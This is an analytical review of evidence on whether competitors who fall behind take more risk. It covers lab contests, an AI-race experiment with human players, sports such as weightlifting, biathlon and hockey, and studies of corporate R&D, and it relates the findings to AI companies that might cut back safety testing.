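The draft concludes that players in a contest take more risk when they evaluate their results more often. The published version, *Myopic risk-taking in tournaments* (Eriksen and Kvaløy, 2014), more cautiously calls this a tendency. The effect of frequent standings on total risk-taking is less certain than the difference in risk-taking between leaders and laggards.

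### Gambling when nobody is behind

Competition can encourage risk-taking even when everyone is level. In *No guts, no glory*, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015) had 192 students play 15 rounds in groups of two or four. Everyone began each round with 100 units, so no lead carried over from earlier rounds. Players could bet any part of the 100 on a lottery with a 20% chance of success, and whoever then had the most units won the round's cash prize.

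The best bet was always zero. In a group of four, a player who bets nothing while the other three bet something wins if all three lose, which happens 51% of the time. Players still bet an average of 36.7 units in groups of four that received no information about the winner, and 17.8 in groups of two. When players in groups of four learned how many units each round's winner had finished with, the average bet rose to about 50. Around nine in ten of these better-informed players bet something in the first round.

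Some people apparently took risks because they thought contests reward boldness. Increasing the lottery's payout from four to ten times the bet barely changed how much they bet, so they weren't simply trying to collect as many units as possible. They also bet more after a winner finished with a high total. Seeing a rival's gamble succeed may therefore encourage others to gamble, even when gambling lowers their chance of winning.

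An experiment that finds more risk-taking in contests than outside them provides little evidence about how being behind affects risk-taking. Researchers can learn that only by comparing players in different positions in the same contest.

### How hard laggards work

Laboratory patent races compare the effort of leaders and followers. They test models such as the one in *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), in which the leader tries harder than the follower and both try harder as the gap narrows.

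*Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested the multi-stage version of this model and found only limited support for it. Players who were level did invest more as they neared the finish, but players in general tended to invest more as they progressed. The gap between players mostly didn't affect investment in the way the model predicts. Leaders invested no more than followers, unless the followers were far behind, and a growing gap didn't turn the race into something close to a monopoly. Players who were moderately behind evidently kept trying when the model predicts they would ease off.

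A newer experiment, reported in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, gives the theory more support. Kassab and Xie (2025) randomly paired people in races to accumulate a target amount of knowledge, and varied who started ahead. Average effort was highest when the two were level, lower for leaders and lowest for followers. People who started behind were also less likely to win. Because the experimenters set the starting positions, the followers' lower effort didn't simply reflect a preference for working less.

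Together with the lottery contests, these results suggest that laggards may take more risk without working harder. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* predicts this combination, but no single experiment here measured both risk and effort. None of these contests let players gain speed by giving up a safety margin.

### An AI race with a safe and an unsafe option

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) comes closest to testing that choice. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online, paired them at random and asked each to play a company in a race for technological supremacy. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. Players could see each other's previous choice, earnings, accumulated risk and progress.

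A round paid each player 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 units if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player with more steps at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2. If the players were level, they shared it.

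Unsafe choices also created a risk of a setback, which wiped out everything a player had earned in the race. Only players who won or tied faced this risk. It equalled the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in three of nine rounds would face a 20% risk if the maximum was 60%.

The table shows what a player could expect to earn from some simple strategies over a race of average length, and how often people chose Unsafe from the second round onwards.

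| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against a rival who is always Safe | Actual share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 56% |

The data supported neither of the two main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered before collecting it. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but people chose Unsafe about equally often at both levels. They also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured by having everyone choose one of six gambles before the race, to predict their choices. But those who had picked riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe.

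The researchers added the 10% version after people didn't behave as their original model predicted. Players chose Unsafe more often in this version than in the other two (a caption in the paper reverses this difference). However, the researchers ran it later and with a different mix of participants. South Africans made up 69% of the analysed players in the 10% version and 23% in the 60% version. Fernández Domingos and Han find no significant difference between the versions once they adjust for nationality and other characteristics.

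### Testing the claim about falling behind

The finding in the paper's title comes from exploratory analyses that the researchers designed after their registered predictions had failed. They used 2,888 decisions by 338 people to estimate how the odds of choosing Unsafe (the probability of Unsafe divided by the probability of Safe) varied with the state of the race.

In the fullest analysis, when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, a player was less likely to choose Unsafe the further ahead they were (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). A player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe at an average gap would have about a 43% chance if their lead were one step larger, and about 57% if it were one step smaller. This analysis controls for the player's choice in the first round. Without this control, the coefficient is −0.238 and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.113).

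The coefficient also applies only after both players have chosen Safe. If the player has just chosen Unsafe, the effect of position rises by 0.466, which is enough to reverse its sign. Adding the relevant coefficients gives the effect of one extra step of lead after each possible pair of choices. A negative number means players chose Unsafe less often when they were further ahead, as the paper's title implies.

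| Previous round | First-round choice left out | First-round choice included | Each pair has its own baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | −0.238 | −0.296 | −0.286 |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −0.037 | −0.078 | +0.106 |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +0.210 | +0.170 | +0.063 |
| Both chose Unsafe | +0.249 | +0.205 | +0.297 |

The last column comes from the type of analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered for testing attitudes to risk. It allows some pairs to be more inclined towards Unsafe than others. In all three columns, the title's claim clearly fits only when both players have just chosen Safe. After a player has chosen Unsafe, being further behind goes with a lower chance of choosing it again. These cases are probably more common, because players chose Unsafe more than half the time.

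The reversal isn't firmly established either, because the paper gives no margins of error for these sums. But simpler versions of the analysis, which estimate one position effect for all cases, don't support the claim in the title. Their coefficients are +0.106 and +0.065, so if anything, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often. Neither estimate is significant at the 5% level.

One feature of the game may hide a real effect of falling behind. Both players move at least one step in every round, and each Unsafe choice adds another half step, so the leader is always the player who has chosen Unsafe more often. People who habitually choose Unsafe will therefore tend to be in front, which makes leaders look reckless. Controlling for the first-round choice removes part of this habit's influence and moves the estimates towards the paper's conclusion. A better measure of habit might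 move them further. Giving one player a random head start, as Kassab and Xie did in their patent race, would address the problem more directly.

### What a laggard has to lose

Even a reliable position effect wouldn't show that people feared falling behind. A player earns 1.4 more units in a round by choosing Unsafe, whatever their rival does. Someone who is certain to lose the race keeps those units without any risk of a setback, so they should choose Unsafe every time, even if losing doesn't worry them.

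In a nine-round race, a player who is certain to win gains at most 1.4 units from each Unsafe choice. If the maximum risk is 90%, each Unsafe choice also adds 10 percentage points to the risk of losing about 110 units, which is an average loss of about 11 units. If the maximum is 10%, the average loss is about 1.2 units, which roughly cancels the gain.

This suggests a way to separate the two explanations. If players respond to the payoffs, the effect of position should be large when the maximum risk is 90% and small when it is 10%. If they simply fear being behind, the effect should appear at every level of risk. The main analyses combine the three versions and estimate one set of position effects, so they don't show whether the effect varies with the maximum risk. Fernández Domingos and Han observe that leaders have less reason to keep taking risks when the maximum risk is high, which is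 what the payoffs imply.

At the highest level of risk, winning could be worse than losing. Suppose one player always chooses Unsafe, while the other starts with Safe and then copies its rival. The second player stays half a step behind for the whole race and earns 16.6 units over nine rounds, with no risk of a setback. The winner has 118.4 units but a 90% chance of losing them, so its average earnings are 11.8.

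In the experiment, Unsafe choices can't hurt a player who loses. Real laggards seldom have this protection. An AI company that skips testing may release a harmful system and face lawsuits or lose customers even if a rival stays ahead. Players in the experiment also risk only their own small bonuses, and one player's setback doesn't hurt anyone else, so their choices can't show how willing people are to create disaster risk for others.

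### Copying a rival's last move

Players responded more consistently to what their rival had just done. In the fullest analysis, if a player who had chosen Safe had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after the rival chose Safe, that chance rose to about 65% after the rival chose Unsafe. The effect of the rival's choice was positive and significant in all four main analyses that included it, whether or not they adjusted for first-round choices.

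The evidence for this association is weaker when the analysis gives each pair its own baseline. The coefficient falls from 0.607 to 0.282 and just misses the conventional threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the original association probably reflects differences between pairs, since two players who influence each other throughout the game tend to develop similar habits. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn against treating any of these estimates as the causal effect of one move on the next, because each choice depends on the whole history of the race.

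The prize gives players a good reason to watch each other closely. If both choose Safe for nine rounds, each earns 59 units on average. If the maximum risk is 60%, a player who chooses Unsafe once while the rival stays Safe wins the whole prize and can expect about 103 units. The rival must then choose Unsafe too to restore the tie. Unsafe choices can therefore spread between players who are almost level, much as a close rival reduces the leader's safety in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

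Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model to explain the overall pattern. Strategies that earn more become more common in the model, and players either always choose the same option or make an initial choice and then copy their rival's previous move. The model roughly reproduces the differences between the three levels of risk, although none of its strategies responds directly to being ahead or behind. It therefore supports the idea that players copy each other, but doesn't separately support the claim in the paper's title.

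Together, these factors leave most of the variation in people's choices unexplained. The race lasted a few minutes and little money was at stake. More than half of the choices were Unsafe even when the maximum risk was 90%, so people may have misjudged the risk, enjoyed gambling or cared more about winning than about £2.

### Role-playing an AI race

Simulation games can include much more of a real race than experiments in which people choose between two buttons. In Intelligence Rising, which Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues have studied, participants play companies and governments developing advanced AI. Such games can include secrecy, negotiation and conflicts between a company and its government. A laggard might try to steal the leader's technology or negotiate a pause.

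This realism makes it harder to isolate the effect of being behind. Teams in a role-play usually have no money or careers at risk, and they may do what they think a company in the story should do. Team members also influence one another, so a session with 20 people may yield only a handful of independent decisions. If the person running the game adapts events to what the teams do, trailing teams in different sessions won't face the same situation.

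A stronger test would give the same scenario to many groups, randomly assign which team starts behind, and record how much testing each team skips. Without that comparison, a trailing team's reckless decision in a simulation is an example of what people might do, but we can't tell whether being behind caused it.

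## Evidence from sport

Sport offers thousands of decisions by people whose careers depend on the result, although athletes are not randomly assigned to start behind. Athletes can usually see the standings during a contest, and their rank often changes several times in an afternoon, so researchers can compare the same athlete's decisions when ahead and when behind.

Results alone are a poor measure of risk, however, because a team that loses heavily may have gambled or just played badly. Researchers need a sport in which competitors reveal what they will attempt before they attempt it.

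### Announced weights

Weightlifters choose how much risk to take by announcing a weight before each attempt. They get three attempts at the snatch, which lifts the bar overhead in one movement, and three at the clean and jerk, which takes two. The best successful lift of each kind counts towards the total, so a heavier weight adds more if the lift succeeds, but the lift is more likely to fail.

Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, used 41,550 observations of 3,763 weightlifters at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. Success rates fell from 73% on the first snatch to 40% on the third, and from 81% on the first clean and jerk to 32% on the third. As a result, a lifter's best and worst interim ranks within a single competition were 6.4 places apart on average.

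Genakos and Pagliero estimated how the announced weight changes with rank, allowing for the lifter's previous announcement and whether that lift succeeded. After a success, the rules require at least 1 kg more. Their strictest version compared each lifter only with the same lifter at other moments of the same competition, so a lifter's general strength or boldness can't produce the result. The table shows how much more weight lifters announced at some lower ranks than in first place.

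| Interim rank | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra weight (kg) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.56 |

These estimates may be biased, because a lifter's earlier attempts affect both the current rank and the next announcement. After correcting for this, Genakos and Pagliero estimate that a lifter in sixth place announces at least 1.8 kg more than the same lifter would in first. They call that half the usual increase between stages, but it is closer to 60% of the averages they report, which are about 3 kg. The extra weight shrinks below sixth place, and lifters below seventeenth place take no more risk than the leader.

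Among neighbouring ranks, risk-taking differs most between first and second place and between third and fourth, where the prizes change most. A lifter in fourth place is one place short of a medal and loses little by dropping to fifth. Last-place aversion can't explain this pattern, since lifters near the bottom are about as cautious as the leader. A general dislike of being behind wouldn't explain the jump in risk-taking just below the medals either.

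A lifter's distance from the nearest rivals also matters. Lifters announced 1.2 kg more than usual when the rival ranked just above them was close and the one just below was far away, and 1.2 kg less in the opposite case.

The gamble is fairly small, and it may even improve the lifter's average result. Each extra kilogram lowers the chance of success by about 1.2 percentage points, so the additional 1.8 kg lowers a sixth-placed lifter's chance by about two points. Suppose a lifter who has already snatched 122 kg could try 126 kg with a 57% chance of success, for an average gain of 2.3 kg. By the same estimate, 128 kg would have a chance of about 55% and an average gain of 3.3 kg. Genakos and Pagliero regard heavier announcements as gambles that a risk-averse person would refuse. That is right if failure leaves the lifter with nothing, but for a lifter who already has a good lift, the heavier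 attempt can be better on average as well as riskier. The finding is therefore firmer evidence that leaders turn down risks than that lifters who are behind will accept a worse average for a chance at a medal.

### Failing from the front

Lifters in first place also fail more often at a given weight. The corrected estimates imply that a lifter is about 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to lift the same weight when in sixth place than when in first.

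Genakos and Pagliero find the same pattern when they account for the total weight a lifter has already attempted, since leaders might be tired, and when they leave out the final stage, where leaders might relax because their place is safe. They suspect that psychological pressure is the cause. Lifters also did about 13 points worse in the more prestigious competitions and about 14 points worse when many rivals had similar scores.

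Evidence about crowds complicates this explanation. *Choking under pressure in front of a supportive audience* (Harb-Wu and Krumer, 2019) studied 16 years of biathlon, a sport that combines cross-country skiing with rifle shooting, and found that the best athletes missed more shots in front of supportive spectators. Weightlifters, by contrast, succeeded more often in their home country. A friendly crowd may help with lifting but hinder aiming, and being ahead might also affect the two tasks differently.

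Together, the two weightlifting results show why it matters to observe how much risk people intend to take. A lifter in sixth place tries a heavier weight than the same lifter would in first, yet succeeds about 9 to 11 percentage points more often. Someone who saw only the failed lifts would wrongly conclude that leaders take the most risk. Counting accidents at AI companies could mislead in the same way, because the leading company might have more accidents without having kept a smaller safety margin than its rivals.

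### Why the hump matters

Risk-taking peaks at sixth place and is lower both above and below it in the ranking, so competitors do not simply gamble more the further they fall behind. A study that compared leaders with everyone else would find only a weak effect, because it would group sixth place with twentieth, and one that compared the top with the very bottom might find none.

A lifter in twentieth place is unlikely to win a medal even with a lucky lift. The hump in risk-taking therefore fits models in which competitors who fall too far behind give up, except that lifters near the bottom only stop taking extra risks. They apparently don't try less hard, since they are more likely than the leaders to succeed at a given weight. A company far behind might likewise keep working steadily on ordinary projects.

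Sixth place has no special meaning outside weightlifting, where fields can include more than 30 lifters, there are three medals, and the order changes at every stage. In a race between five AI developers with one large prize, the developer most willing to gamble might be the second or third, depending on which of them could still win the prize with one lucky result and whether the market rewards only the winner.

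### Rivals above and below

Most competitors have someone to catch and someone to hold off, so their interim rank combines two pressures. Nishihata and Otani (2024), in *Reference Points, Risk-Taking Behavior, and Competitive Outcomes in Sequential Settings*, separated these pressures using 246,521 observations from official amateur bench-press competitions. Lifters have three attempts and usually about a minute after each one to declare their next weight. When declaring, a lifter often knows what the rival ranked just below has declared, but has to guess what the rival just above will try.

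Nishihata and Otani measured the pressure from each rival as the gap between that rival's declared or predicted weight and the lifter's best lift so far. The table shows how much a lifter's chosen weight rose when that gap was 10 kg larger.

| Attempt | Rival below | Rival above |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 1.1 kg | 4.5 kg |
| Third | 0.6 kg | 4.1 kg |

Lifters thus added much more risk to catch someone than to hold someone off. Nishihata and Otani had expected loss aversion to make losing a place matter more than gaining one, and they do find signs of it in lifters' success rates. On the third attempt, lifters who would lose a place if they failed were 3.3 percentage points more likely to succeed, while those who would pass the rival above them if they succeeded were 3.8 points less likely to do so.

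The second figure may partly reflect heavier weights. Nishihata and Otani adjust for how far each attempt exceeds the lifter's personal best, but their estimates imply that an extra kilogram lowers the chance of success by only about a tenth of a point. In weightlifting the drop is more than ten times as large. If the adjustment understates how hard heavy attempts are, ambitious lifters will appear to perform badly under pressure when they have only chosen a difficult weight.

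The findings from the two sports also seem to conflict on how athletes respond to rivals ranked below them. A close pursuer and a distant leader made weightlifters more cautious, while pressure from below made bench pressers slightly bolder. However, the measures differ. A safe lift may be enough to hold off a rival who is merely close, but not one who has already declared a heavier weight. Similarly, a leading company could be careful while its rival is a little behind, but feel it has to respond once the rival announces a better product.

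The analysis assumes that each extra kilogram of gap has the same effect, so it couldn't have detected a hump like the one in weightlifting. It also compares different lifters, whose confidence may differ. *Gender differences in choosing fast and slow* (Abrahams, 2026) examined a million sequences of choices in powerlifting, which combines the bench press with two other lifts. Men consistently overestimated their abilities when they had between half an hour and several hours to plan, and failed their opening attempts. After a miss, they were also less likely than women to adjust enough for the next type of lift. When lifters had only a minute to decide, the difference in performance between men and women narrowed.

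Overconfidence could produce a misleading link between rank and risk, though Abrahams didn't study rank. Someone who attempts too much will miss, fall behind and then attempt too much again, so people who are behind will look reckless even if being behind doesn't change how much risk they take. A constant tendency of this kind could explain part of the bench-press result, but it can't explain Genakos and Pagliero's result, because they compare each lifter's own attempts within the same competition.

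### Trading accuracy for speed

Biathletes, unlike weightlifters, can gain speed by taking a risk, which makes their choice more like cutting a safety margin. They ski several laps with shooting rounds in between, and in the events considered here each missed shot adds a 150-metre penalty loop. Skiing hard just before shooting saves time but makes it harder to hold the rifle steady.

Gürtler, Struth and Thon (2022), in *Competition and Risk-Taking*, analysed 130 World Cup biathlon races in which all the athletes were on the course together. They measured risk by how fast an athlete skied the last stretch before the fourth and final shooting round. Skiing it one standard deviation faster raised the number of misses by about 6%. In one men's race at the 2017 World Championships, that would have saved 2.9 seconds on a stretch of about 101 seconds and raised the average number of misses from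 0.63 to about 0.67. Each miss adds a little under half a minute, so the extra misses would have added about one second on average. The athlete would still have saved time overall, unless the effort also slowed the final lap.

Athletes skied about 0.2 standard deviations faster when one rival was within five seconds in front of them than when none was. A single rival within five seconds behind them had about a quarter of that effect. Athletes sped up less when the nearest rivals were further away. This agrees with Gürtler and colleagues' model, in which laggards take fewer risks as the gap widens. In the model, close rivalry can also make leaders hurry.

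A speed-up of 0.2 standard deviations implies only about 1% more misses, so the effect on accuracy, which stands in for safety here, is tiny. Athletes may also ski faster behind a rival because the rival shelters them from the wind, which would explain why rivals in front have a larger effect than rivals behind. Gürtler and colleagues think this unlikely, because close competition had a larger effect in the fourth lap than in the third, and shelter should help equally in both.

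These results are more about how close competitors are than about their rank, which the analysis holds constant. They resemble Armstrong and colleagues' prediction that narrow gaps are dangerous even for the competitor in front. Gürtler and colleagues advise managers not to reward employees for outperforming each other, and not to tell them who is ahead, in what they call guardian jobs, where a mistake is disastrous and excellent work is only slightly better than average work. Safety testing at an AI company seems a good example of a guardian job, but the company can't avoid knowing its own position in the race.

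### Gambling too late

Coaches decide for whole teams, so their choices are somewhat closer to an organisation's. Genakos and Pagliero note that Grund and Gürtler found in 2005 that losing football teams were more likely to make a risky substitution. Substitutions are useful evidence because coaches choose them deliberately. Three-point attempts in basketball are harder to interpret. The leading team decides which shots to defend most closely, so a losing team may take more three-pointers partly because its opponents let it.

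In ice hockey, teams that were behind traditionally gambled later than they should have. According to TSN (2018), the Canadian sports network, coaches pulled the goalkeeper with about 70 seconds left if they were one goal down and about 100 seconds left if they were further behind, whereas Asness and Brown calculated that they should do it with 340 seconds left when one goal down and 700 seconds left when two goals down. Coaches gambled earlier when they were further behind, but they also missed the calculated time by more.

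A rough calculation using the scoring rates that Asness and Brown estimated shows why coaches might hesitate. The calculation is for a team one goal down with 340 seconds left, and it covers only which team scores next.

| When the team pulls its goalkeeper | Trailing team scores next | Opponent scores next | Neither scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| With 70 seconds left | 20% | 26% | 54% |
| With 340 seconds left | 23% | 50% | 27% |

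Pulling the goalkeeper early adds about three percentage points to the chance of drawing level, but nearly doubles the chance of conceding first. A coach who worries about his reputation has a reason to wait, because people easily remember embarrassing goals into an empty net, and the gain is hard to notice from one game to the next.

Habit may matter as much as embarrassment, since a competitor that is behind may pass up a gamble it has never prepared to take. When the United States led the Soviet Union 4–3 at the 1980 Winter Olympics, the Soviet coach, Viktor Tikhonov, never replaced his goalkeeper with a sixth attacker. Asness and Brown quote one of his players, Sergei Starikov, who recalled that the team hadn't even practised it, because Tikhonov didn't believe in it.

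Trailing teams have since begun pulling their goalkeepers earlier, as The Spokesman-Review's *Here’s why the Kraken and other NHL teams are pulling goalies earlier* (2022) reports. TSN dates the first big shift to the 2014–15 season, about when analysts began publishing work on the question. The right moment also depends on where the puck is, which the model in *A Modification to Pull the Goalie that Takes the State of Play* takes into account, so a coach who waits a little for a good position isn't necessarily being timid.

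Hockey coaches needed many games every season, and public statistics on all of them, to move towards the better strategy. Leaders of an AI company have no comparable record to learn from. They may gamble less than would be best for them, as the coaches did, or misjudge the odds and gamble when they shouldn't. But hockey suggests that laggards who are cautious at first may not stay cautious once someone shows them that gambling more would improve their chances.

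### Being slightly behind

A well-known claim about basketball concerns motivation rather than risk-taking. Berger and Pope argued in 2011 that being slightly behind can help a team win by making players try harder. They reported that teams one point down at half-time won more often than teams one point up.

Taking more risks couldn't by itself turn a team that expects to lose into the favourite, because extra variance can bring its chance of winning closer to 50% but never above it. To become the favourite, the team has to improve its average performance by working harder or playing better. The claim is therefore about effort, and even if true, it wouldn't show that competitors who are behind take more risks.

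The idea that being slightly behind makes winning more likely also hasn't held up well. Teeselink and colleagues tested it in 2023 with large samples from four sports and, according to Nishihata and Otani's summary, rejected it for basketball, football and rugby. That doesn't rule out extra effort, since players could try harder without performing better.

### What athletes can't gamble with

All of these gambles can do only limited harm, and it falls almost entirely on the athlete or team that takes them. A failed lift uses one attempt, a missed shot adds 150 metres, and a goal into an empty net counts as only one goal. Most of the losers can compete again within weeks or months.

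Sport also fixes many of the standards that a competitor in business might try to lower. In the bench press, the lifter must hold the bar motionless on the chest until a referee gives the command to press, and at least two of the three referees must approve the lift. Skipping the pause would make the lift easier, but the referees would reject it. A lifter who is behind can choose a heavier weight but can't lower the standard. An AI developer that wants to catch up, however, may be able to shorten its tests, decide for itself whether they were good enough, and release the system before anyone outside the company has checked.

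## Evidence from firms and research races

A company that falls behind has more options than an athlete mid-contest. It can raise its research budget, start a riskier project or leave the industry. Studies of companies often report only that trailing firms "innovate more", which could result from more spending, riskier projects or both.

A disk drive manufacturer whose drive had the highest storage density could take many customers from its competitors, as the forum post *Is AI like disk drives?* points out, so density gives a clear measure of who was ahead. Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, found that firms behind the leader innovated more. The pattern was weaker among firms that made drives for their own use and when many new firms were entering, where Lerner thought rivalry might matter less. This is some evidence that trailing firms were responding to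 their competitors.

But a better drive alone doesn't show that a trailing firm took more risk. The firm could have bet on an unusual design, but it could also have spent more or copied what the leader had already shown to be possible. The leader also has a reason to wait, because its new drive would take sales from its old one, which economists call the replacement effect. Igami estimated a model of the disk-drive industry from 1981 to 1998 and found that this effect could explain at least 51% of the delay between new entrants' innovations and those of established firms. The established firms were slow even though they had lower costs and strong reasons to move first. A slow leader may therefore be protecting its sales rather than avoiding risk.

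### How much firms spend

Economists often use drug companies as an example of a research race. In *Racing To Invest?*, Cockburn and Henderson (1994) tested whether these companies really race, using confidential records of what ten of them spent on individual research programmes, such as the search for one type of antidepressant. If the companies were racing, each should have spent more on a programme when its rivals did.

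Two companies might also raise their spending at the same time because both read about the same discovery. To account for this, Cockburn and Henderson tracked the 100 most cited papers in the life sciences each year and treated them as news that could start a race.

Cockburn's chapter in *Risk and Return* (1999), a book from the health-economics institute OHE, reports that the best predictor of a programme's budget was its budget the year before, and that almost nothing else mattered. Sales of related drugs had a small effect, and rivals' spending had none. The finding on rivals is slightly less clear-cut in the original article, which reports a weak correlation between rivals' budgets that didn't hold up once the analysis allowed for new scientific opportunities.

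Drug companies whose competitors produced 10% more important patents per research dollar than average produced about 2% more themselves. In a winner-take-all race, a rival's success would instead leave less for everyone else. One company's discovery also left room for others to sell similar drugs. Squibb patented the blood-pressure drug captopril in 1977, and by the time Cockburn wrote, at least 12 drugs of that type existed. Cockburn concludes that drug research offers many prizes, so a company that is behind can do well without overtaking anyone.

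Cockburn and Henderson compared rivals' spending without sorting the companies into leaders and laggards, so these results don't show that laggards ignore their position. Cockburn points out that a company may give up when a rival has too great a head start, as in some patent-race models. If some trailing companies speed up and others give up, the average response could be close to zero. The data also cover only the discovery of promising compounds, so they can't show whether a trailing company hurries a drug through clinical trials, where the danger to patients arises.

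In a much larger sample, firms did spend more on research, relative to their size, after falling behind. Keum, in *Penalizing the Underdogs?*, analysed 56,443 yearly records of American public companies from 1973 to 2000. Keum counted a company as a laggard in any year when its return on assets (profit divided by assets) was below the median for its industry. But about half the companies in an industry are laggards by this definition, and 52% of them were back above the median a year later. For many of them, being behind meant having a bad year, which is quite different from trailing a rival by a generation of technology.

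### Which projects they choose

Khanna and Iansiti (1997), in *Firm Asymmetries and Sequential R&D*, did fieldwork at every mainframe computer manufacturer in the world and studied the targets these companies set for successive stages of research. Companies with larger market shares set more aggressive targets, and so did companies with more resources.

Khanna and Iansiti see this as support for the mechanism behind the replacement effect. A company that already sells many mainframes gains less from launching a new one, so it presumably loses less by taking longer over a more ambitious design. An ambitious target is easier to miss, which suggests that the leader took more risk. But a rich company may be able to pay for several designs at once, so that one failure doesn't end the project. The result therefore shows who aimed highest, but is only indirect evidence of who accepted the most variance.

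Keum used patent data to study project risk more closely. Companies that had lagged filed about 3% more patents two years later if courts in their home state left them free to dismiss staff. From the 1970s onwards, courts in many states began to enforce implied promises of job security, such as a manager telling an employee that the job was theirs for as long as they wanted it. Once a state's courts did so, the increase disappeared there. The decline was mostly in unusual or important patents. The number of patents that combined technologies in familiar ways didn't fall, and nearly 40% of the overall decline came from patents in the top 5% of their field by citations.

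Without the rule, laggards produced more patents that were highly cited and more that nobody cited. Bolder projects would have this effect, but so would filing more patents of the usual kind. Once Keum controls for research spending, laggards no longer file significantly more patents, so greater effort may explain much of the increase. The losses among novel and highly cited patents are better evidence that laggards had also changed the kind of work they did.

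Because states adopted the rule at different times, comparing them gives fairly strong evidence about the effect of employment law. The evidence about falling behind is weaker, because companies didn't fall behind at random. In the simpler analyses, which pool states with and without the rule, companies that were behind filed no more patents than other companies.

A company may also be behind because it took a risk. For example, a company with assets of $200 million and a profit of $20 million has a return of 10%, in an industry where the median is 9%. If it spends an extra $6 million on a speculative project, its return falls to 7% and it counts as a laggard. When the project produces patents two years later, the company seems to have taken the risk because it was behind, even though its return was above the median until it paid for the project.

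Keum checked for this by looking only at companies whose return had just risen but was still below the median, and the results held. The check helps, but these companies could still include some that were recovering from the cost of an earlier gamble. Races that end almost in a tie could offer a cleaner test, and IPWatchdog's *How Patent Races Impact Innovation* (2020) describes a way to find them. The patent office keeps new applications secret for a while, so two companies sometimes file for the same invention without knowing about each other. If they file within days of each other, luck largely decides which is ahead, and any later difference in their behaviour is more likely to result from winning or losing.

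Keil (2023), in *(In)consistent performance feedback and the locus of search*, found that global drug companies below the target for their main goal searched more for new ideas in technologies they didn't know well, and more outside the company. Unfamiliar technology is probably riskier, but buying or licensing an idea from outside might not be, because another organisation may already have shown that it works.

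A laggard may even choose a long shot because the conventional approach has become too expensive. *Two Ways to the Top* (Andrews, 2016) gives the example of Bednorz and Müller, superconductor researchers at an IBM laboratory in Zurich. In the mid-1980s, most researchers expected the next advance to come from organic compounds. Neither man was an expert in these, and catching up with the experts would have taken longer with each passing year. They tried perovskites, a family of oxides, and found a compound that superconducted at 30 kelvin, far above the previous record. In Andrews's model, the conventional method costs more the further behind a firm is, while the eccentric method costs the same at any distance. A firm far enough behind therefore switches to the eccentric method, even if it has no preference for variance.

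### Who leaves

The Zurich research is famous because it succeeded. Trailing researchers who tried equally strange materials and found nothing are much harder to trace, as are companies that gambled and closed.

In the disk-drive industry of the 1970s and 1980s, laggards close behind the leaders tended to catch up, while those further behind were more likely to leave. Franco and Filson (2000), in *Knowledge Diffusion through Employee Mobility*, attribute this finding to Lerner. Their own data on the industry from 1977 to 1997 support the related prediction that firms with less technical knowledge are less likely to survive. Any later survey of the industry will therefore miss many of the laggards.

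Leaving out failed firms can badly distort the evidence. Suppose 200 firms are far behind, and half of them gamble. The gamble saves a firm 30% of the time and otherwise ruins it, while all the cautious firms survive. A researcher who studies only the survivors would find 130 firms, 30 of which gambled. It would look as if 23% of the laggards had gambled, rather than 50%, and as if every gamble had worked.

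Lerner's analysis allows for firms entering and leaving the industry. Keum's analysis has no later patents to count for companies that fell behind and closed within two years, so it may understate how often desperate companies gamble. It could also overstate how often laggards respond at all, if the companies that closed were the ones that gave up.

### Targets and survival

Management researchers have also studied what companies do when their results are disappointing. In 1980 Edward Bowman reported that, within most of the industries he examined, companies with higher average returns also had steadier returns. This puzzled people who had learned from finance that investors are paid for taking risk. Bowman later suggested that troubled companies might be seeking risk, which would make their returns less steady.

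However, the variability of a company's profits is a poor measure of how much risk it chose to take. Suppose two companies make the same cautious decisions and earn 10% a year. If one has a factory fire and loses 30% in one year out of five, its average return falls to 2%, and the standard deviation of its returns rises from 0 to 16 percentage points. It then looks like a weak performer and a risk-taker, though it made the same decisions as the other company. A few such accidents in each industry would produce some of Bowman's pattern even if managers never responded to poor results.

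James March and Zur Shapira argued in 1987 that managers' appetite for risk changes as their attention shifts between a target and survival, the two reference points in *Aspirations or survival*. A company that hoped to earn $100 million and earned $60 million, but has plenty of cash, will probably focus on the missing $40 million and gamble to recover it. If it had only two months of cash left, its managers might think mainly about making payroll and refuse the same gamble.

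Staw, Sandelands and Dutton argued that threats make organisations rigid, which also predicts caution in a crisis, but for a different reason. A company thinking about survival may weigh its options and choose the safe one, whereas a rigid company hardly considers alternatives. They expected rigidity to help when the threat was familiar, since the usual response would then be right, and to do most harm when conditions had changed greatly. An established firm facing a new technology would be in the second situation.

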